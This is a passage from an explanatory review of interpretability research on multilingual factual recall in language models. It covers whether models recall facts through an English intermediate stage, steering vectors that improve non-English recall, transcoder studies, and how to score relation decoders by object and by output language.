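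For the Japanese prompts that the model answered correctly, the English answer began to rise around layer 10 and was the top token on average at layer 21. The Japanese answer overtook it only in the very last layers. The researchers therefore used layer 21 to classify the errors in all five non-English languages. In 22% of the errors, the correct English answer was the top token at that layer, which suggests a translation failure. The other 78% appear to be recall failures.

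This division depends heavily on the layer. The percentages below come from the study's counts for 508 correct and 1,877 wrong answers.

| Layer | Correct final answers with the English answer on top | Wrong final answers with the English answer on top |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 55% | 12% |
| 21 | 76% | 22% |
| 22 | 80% | 25% |
| 24 | 76% | 23% |
| 26 | 55% | 51% |
| 27 | 55% | 43% |

At layer 26, translation would account for half of the errors. Some of this increase may come from the scoring rule, which accepted any token in the English answer, even a short fragment. The model may also have been about to answer in English, which would count as wrong for a Japanese prompt. In the first column, 24% of the correct answers did not have the English answer ranked first at layer 21, so the model can apparently reach the right word without a visible English step.

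Another experiment tested whether recall in other languages uses the same components as recall in English. For each relation, the researchers found the five attention heads that mattered most for correct English answers and disabled them in non-English prompts. This did considerable damage when the model had answered correctly, but had almost no effect when it had answered wrongly. Wrong answers therefore seem to come from processing that largely bypasses these heads. The result is good evidence that the languages share components, but it does not show that those components work in English, because the researchers found the heads with English prompts and a search with French prompts might have found the same ones.

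### Two vectors that improve recall

The model translated 56% of the answers correctly when a prompt asked it to, far more than it recalled. To make use of this ability, the researchers averaged the last token's state over translation prompts and over factual prompts, and added the difference to the state in a factual prompt:

$$h \leftarrow h + \left(\bar{h}_{\text{translation}} - \bar{h}_{\text{recall}}\right)$$

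Adding this vector at layer 21 raised the share of correct English answers that became correct final answers from 40% to 68%, averaged over the five languages.

A second vector, which targets recall, is the average state from prompts with five solved examples. The researchers added it at layer 3 with twice its normal strength. Neither vector is specific to a language or relation. The table shows accuracy on facts that the researchers did not use to compute the vectors.

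| Language | No vector | Translation vector | Recall vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2.4% | 24.7% | 36.3% | 41.8% |
| Japanese | 6.5% | 19.5% | 31.5% | 33.9% |
| Korean | 10.5% | 24.2% | 29.0% | 29.0% |
| French | 46.4% | 47.2% | 46.0% | 48.4% |
| Spanish | 36.2% | 41.2% | 54.0% | 52.8% |
| All five | 20.1% | 31.5% | 39.4% | 41.2% |
| English | 61.3% | 58.9% | 72.2% | 63.7% |

On KLAR, the two vectors together improved accuracy in 11 of 12 languages. With the recall vector added, disabling the English heads damaged answers that had not previously depended on them.

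The gain in English, from 61% to 72%, suggests that the recall vector works partly by helping the model recognise that it should answer a question. Some of the apparent recall failures may therefore be failures to identify the task, especially in Chinese, where accuracy began at 2%. Putting five solved examples in the prompt worked even better. Hernandez and colleagues used such examples when building their decoders, so a comparison between languages should include them in every language.

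Training can also improve recall, but the best method depends on the model. Von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, trained OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice questions in 12 languages, then tested them on KLAR, where they had to produce the answer. Training OLMo-2, which is mostly English, to match its own English answers raised its accuracy by 11.8 percentage points in the languages used for training. The best method for Qwen, which is more multilingual, rewarded correct answers across all languages without giving English a special role, and raised accuracy by 9.4 points. Additional training on translated texts lowered accuracy in both models, by 7.5 and 8.8 points.

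### English, or a form common to many languages?

*Paths Not Taken* interprets the middle stage as English recall followed by translation. Wang and colleagues see it as a space of concepts that is biased towards English in some models. They identified the language of the top ten tokens at each layer and found mostly English in the middle-to-upper layers of LLaMA2. In the same layers of BLOOM, whose training text was more balanced, they found a mix of mainly European languages.

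In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar mixture when two models translated single words from Spanish, Hindi or Telugu into 36 languages. English was the most common language among correct answers in the middle layers, but it made up only 31% of them in Aya-23 and 49% in Llama-3.1. Most of the rest were in other languages with plenty of training text.

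All these results depend on the logit lens, which may exaggerate the role of English. A middle-layer state could represent a city in no particular language, and the output layer might still give "London" the highest score because English words are common in training. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, tested this by applying other methods to the same states. The tuned lens uses a learned linear conversion to make a middle-layer state resemble a final one before passing it to the output layer. Another method compares the state with typical states for each language at that layer. Both gave less weight to English than the logit lens did, and more to the languages of the task.

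But these methods have biases too. The tuned lens learns to predict the final state, so it may favour the language of the output. The comparison with typical states may detect the language of the prompt instead of the language in which the model represents the answer. Bayazit and colleagues say their results cannot determine which method is right.

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) addressed the question by controlling the training data. They trained small 12-layer models on five languages, with English making up 20 to 90% of the text. They trained another model on only French, German, Arabic and Chinese.

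To compare the models, they used cross-layer transcoders, which are separate networks that learn to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLPs from a small number of active features. A feature in one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers. If $p_l(f)$ is the share of feature $f$'s activity that occurs in language $l$, its multilingual score is

$$H(f) = -\sum_l p_l(f)\log p_l(f)$$

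After rescaling, the score is 0 for a feature active in only one language and 1 for a feature equally active in all of them. In every 12-layer model, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output. The model without English had the same pattern, so a shared middle stage can form without English.

English still had some influence when it was included in the training text. As its share rose, the overlap between its features and those of other languages increased from 77% to 84%. However, the main models had only about 178 million parameters. A feature that is active in several languages also may not have the same role in each. The prompts dealt mostly with topics like seasons and weekdays, so the study provides little direct evidence about named subjects.

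The same study found that features in the last layers help determine the language of the output. Replacing one language's late features with another's made words in the second language rank much higher, but the correct word usually ranked first only after further changes. Weak late features also seemed to explain some errors in Arabic, Chinese and German. In Arabic, the tokenizer often split words into small fragments, and the model used its first few layers to reassemble them. A relation decoder for Arabic might therefore need subject states from a later layer than a decoder for English.

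The best causal evidence for a special role for English comes from Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*. They took translation prompts that a model handled badly and replaced the last token's state with one from a prompt that it handled well. In Gemma-3-4B, states from prompts asking for English began to switch the output to English at layers 15 and 16. The content of the copied state did not matter at those layers, since a state from an unrelated sentence worked just as well as one from the same sentence. Content began to make a difference at layer 17. For most other target languages, copying the state did not switch the output language until layers 22 to 24, and then only in a minority of cases. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same order at different layers.

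The copied states came from prompts that asked for English, so the experiment shows that English can take effect early but not that every prompt passes through English. Some other well-resourced languages that use the Latin alphabet also took effect early. The order seen in translation may not apply to factual recall, because in two of the models that Fierro and colleagues studied, the relation reached the last token before the output language did.

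Overall, the evidence favours a middle stage that many languages share, with a bias towards English that depends on the training data. A relation decoder that returns "London" for a French subject state adds little to this evidence. Such a decoder would be built from English final states, so it would tend to output English even if the French state had no connection to English.

### Scoring the object and its language separately

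A test of transfer should therefore count the object as correct in any language and report the score for the target language separately. Suppose a decoder built from English is tested on 50 countries whose capitals have different names in English and French. If it returns the English name for 40, the French name for four and a wrong answer for six, it returns the right object for 88% of the countries but the French name for only 8%.

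Comparing the decoder with the model's own French answer helps to locate the errors:

| Decoder's output | Model's French answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Londres | Londres | The decoder finds the object and the right output language |
| London | Londres | The decoder finds the object but keeps the English output language |
| London | Wrong city | The subject state contains the fact, but the model fails at a later step |
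| Wrong city | Londres | The decoder misses a fact that the model can recall |
| Wrong city | Wrong city | The fact may be missing from the subject state, or the decoder cannot read it |

The third case would not prove a translation failure, since the model might instead have failed to extract the city from the subject. A researcher could distinguish these errors by checking whether the correct city appears, in any language, at the last token before the final layers.

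Bafna and colleagues used a similar check for word translation. They counted the task as solved if the correct word appeared in any language other than the source language at any of the layers they examined before the last. They then estimated how many of the final errors were due to translation:

$$\text{translation share} = \frac{\text{words solved in a middle layer} - \text{words correct at the end}}{\text{words wrong at the end}}$$

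Bafna and colleagues found that translation accounted for more than half of the errors in 65% of language pairs for Aya-23 and 78% for Llama-3.1. In *Paths Not Taken*, it accounted for only 22% of errors. These estimates are not directly comparable. *Paths Not Taken* required the English answer to appear at one particular layer, while Bafna and colleagues accepted many languages and layers, which gives a correct word more chances to appear. Their task was also to translate single words, which requires no factual recall. A study of decoders should report how its results change with the layers and languages it accepts.

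Accepting more names makes accidental matches more likely for a decoder as well. Shuffling the countries would show how often this happens.

When both the decoder and the model fail, the subject's name may be the cause. This can be tested by putting the English name in the French prompt, as in "La capitale de United Kingdom est". If the decoder then returned "London", the original failure would probably have come from the French name, before any step that chooses the language of the answer.
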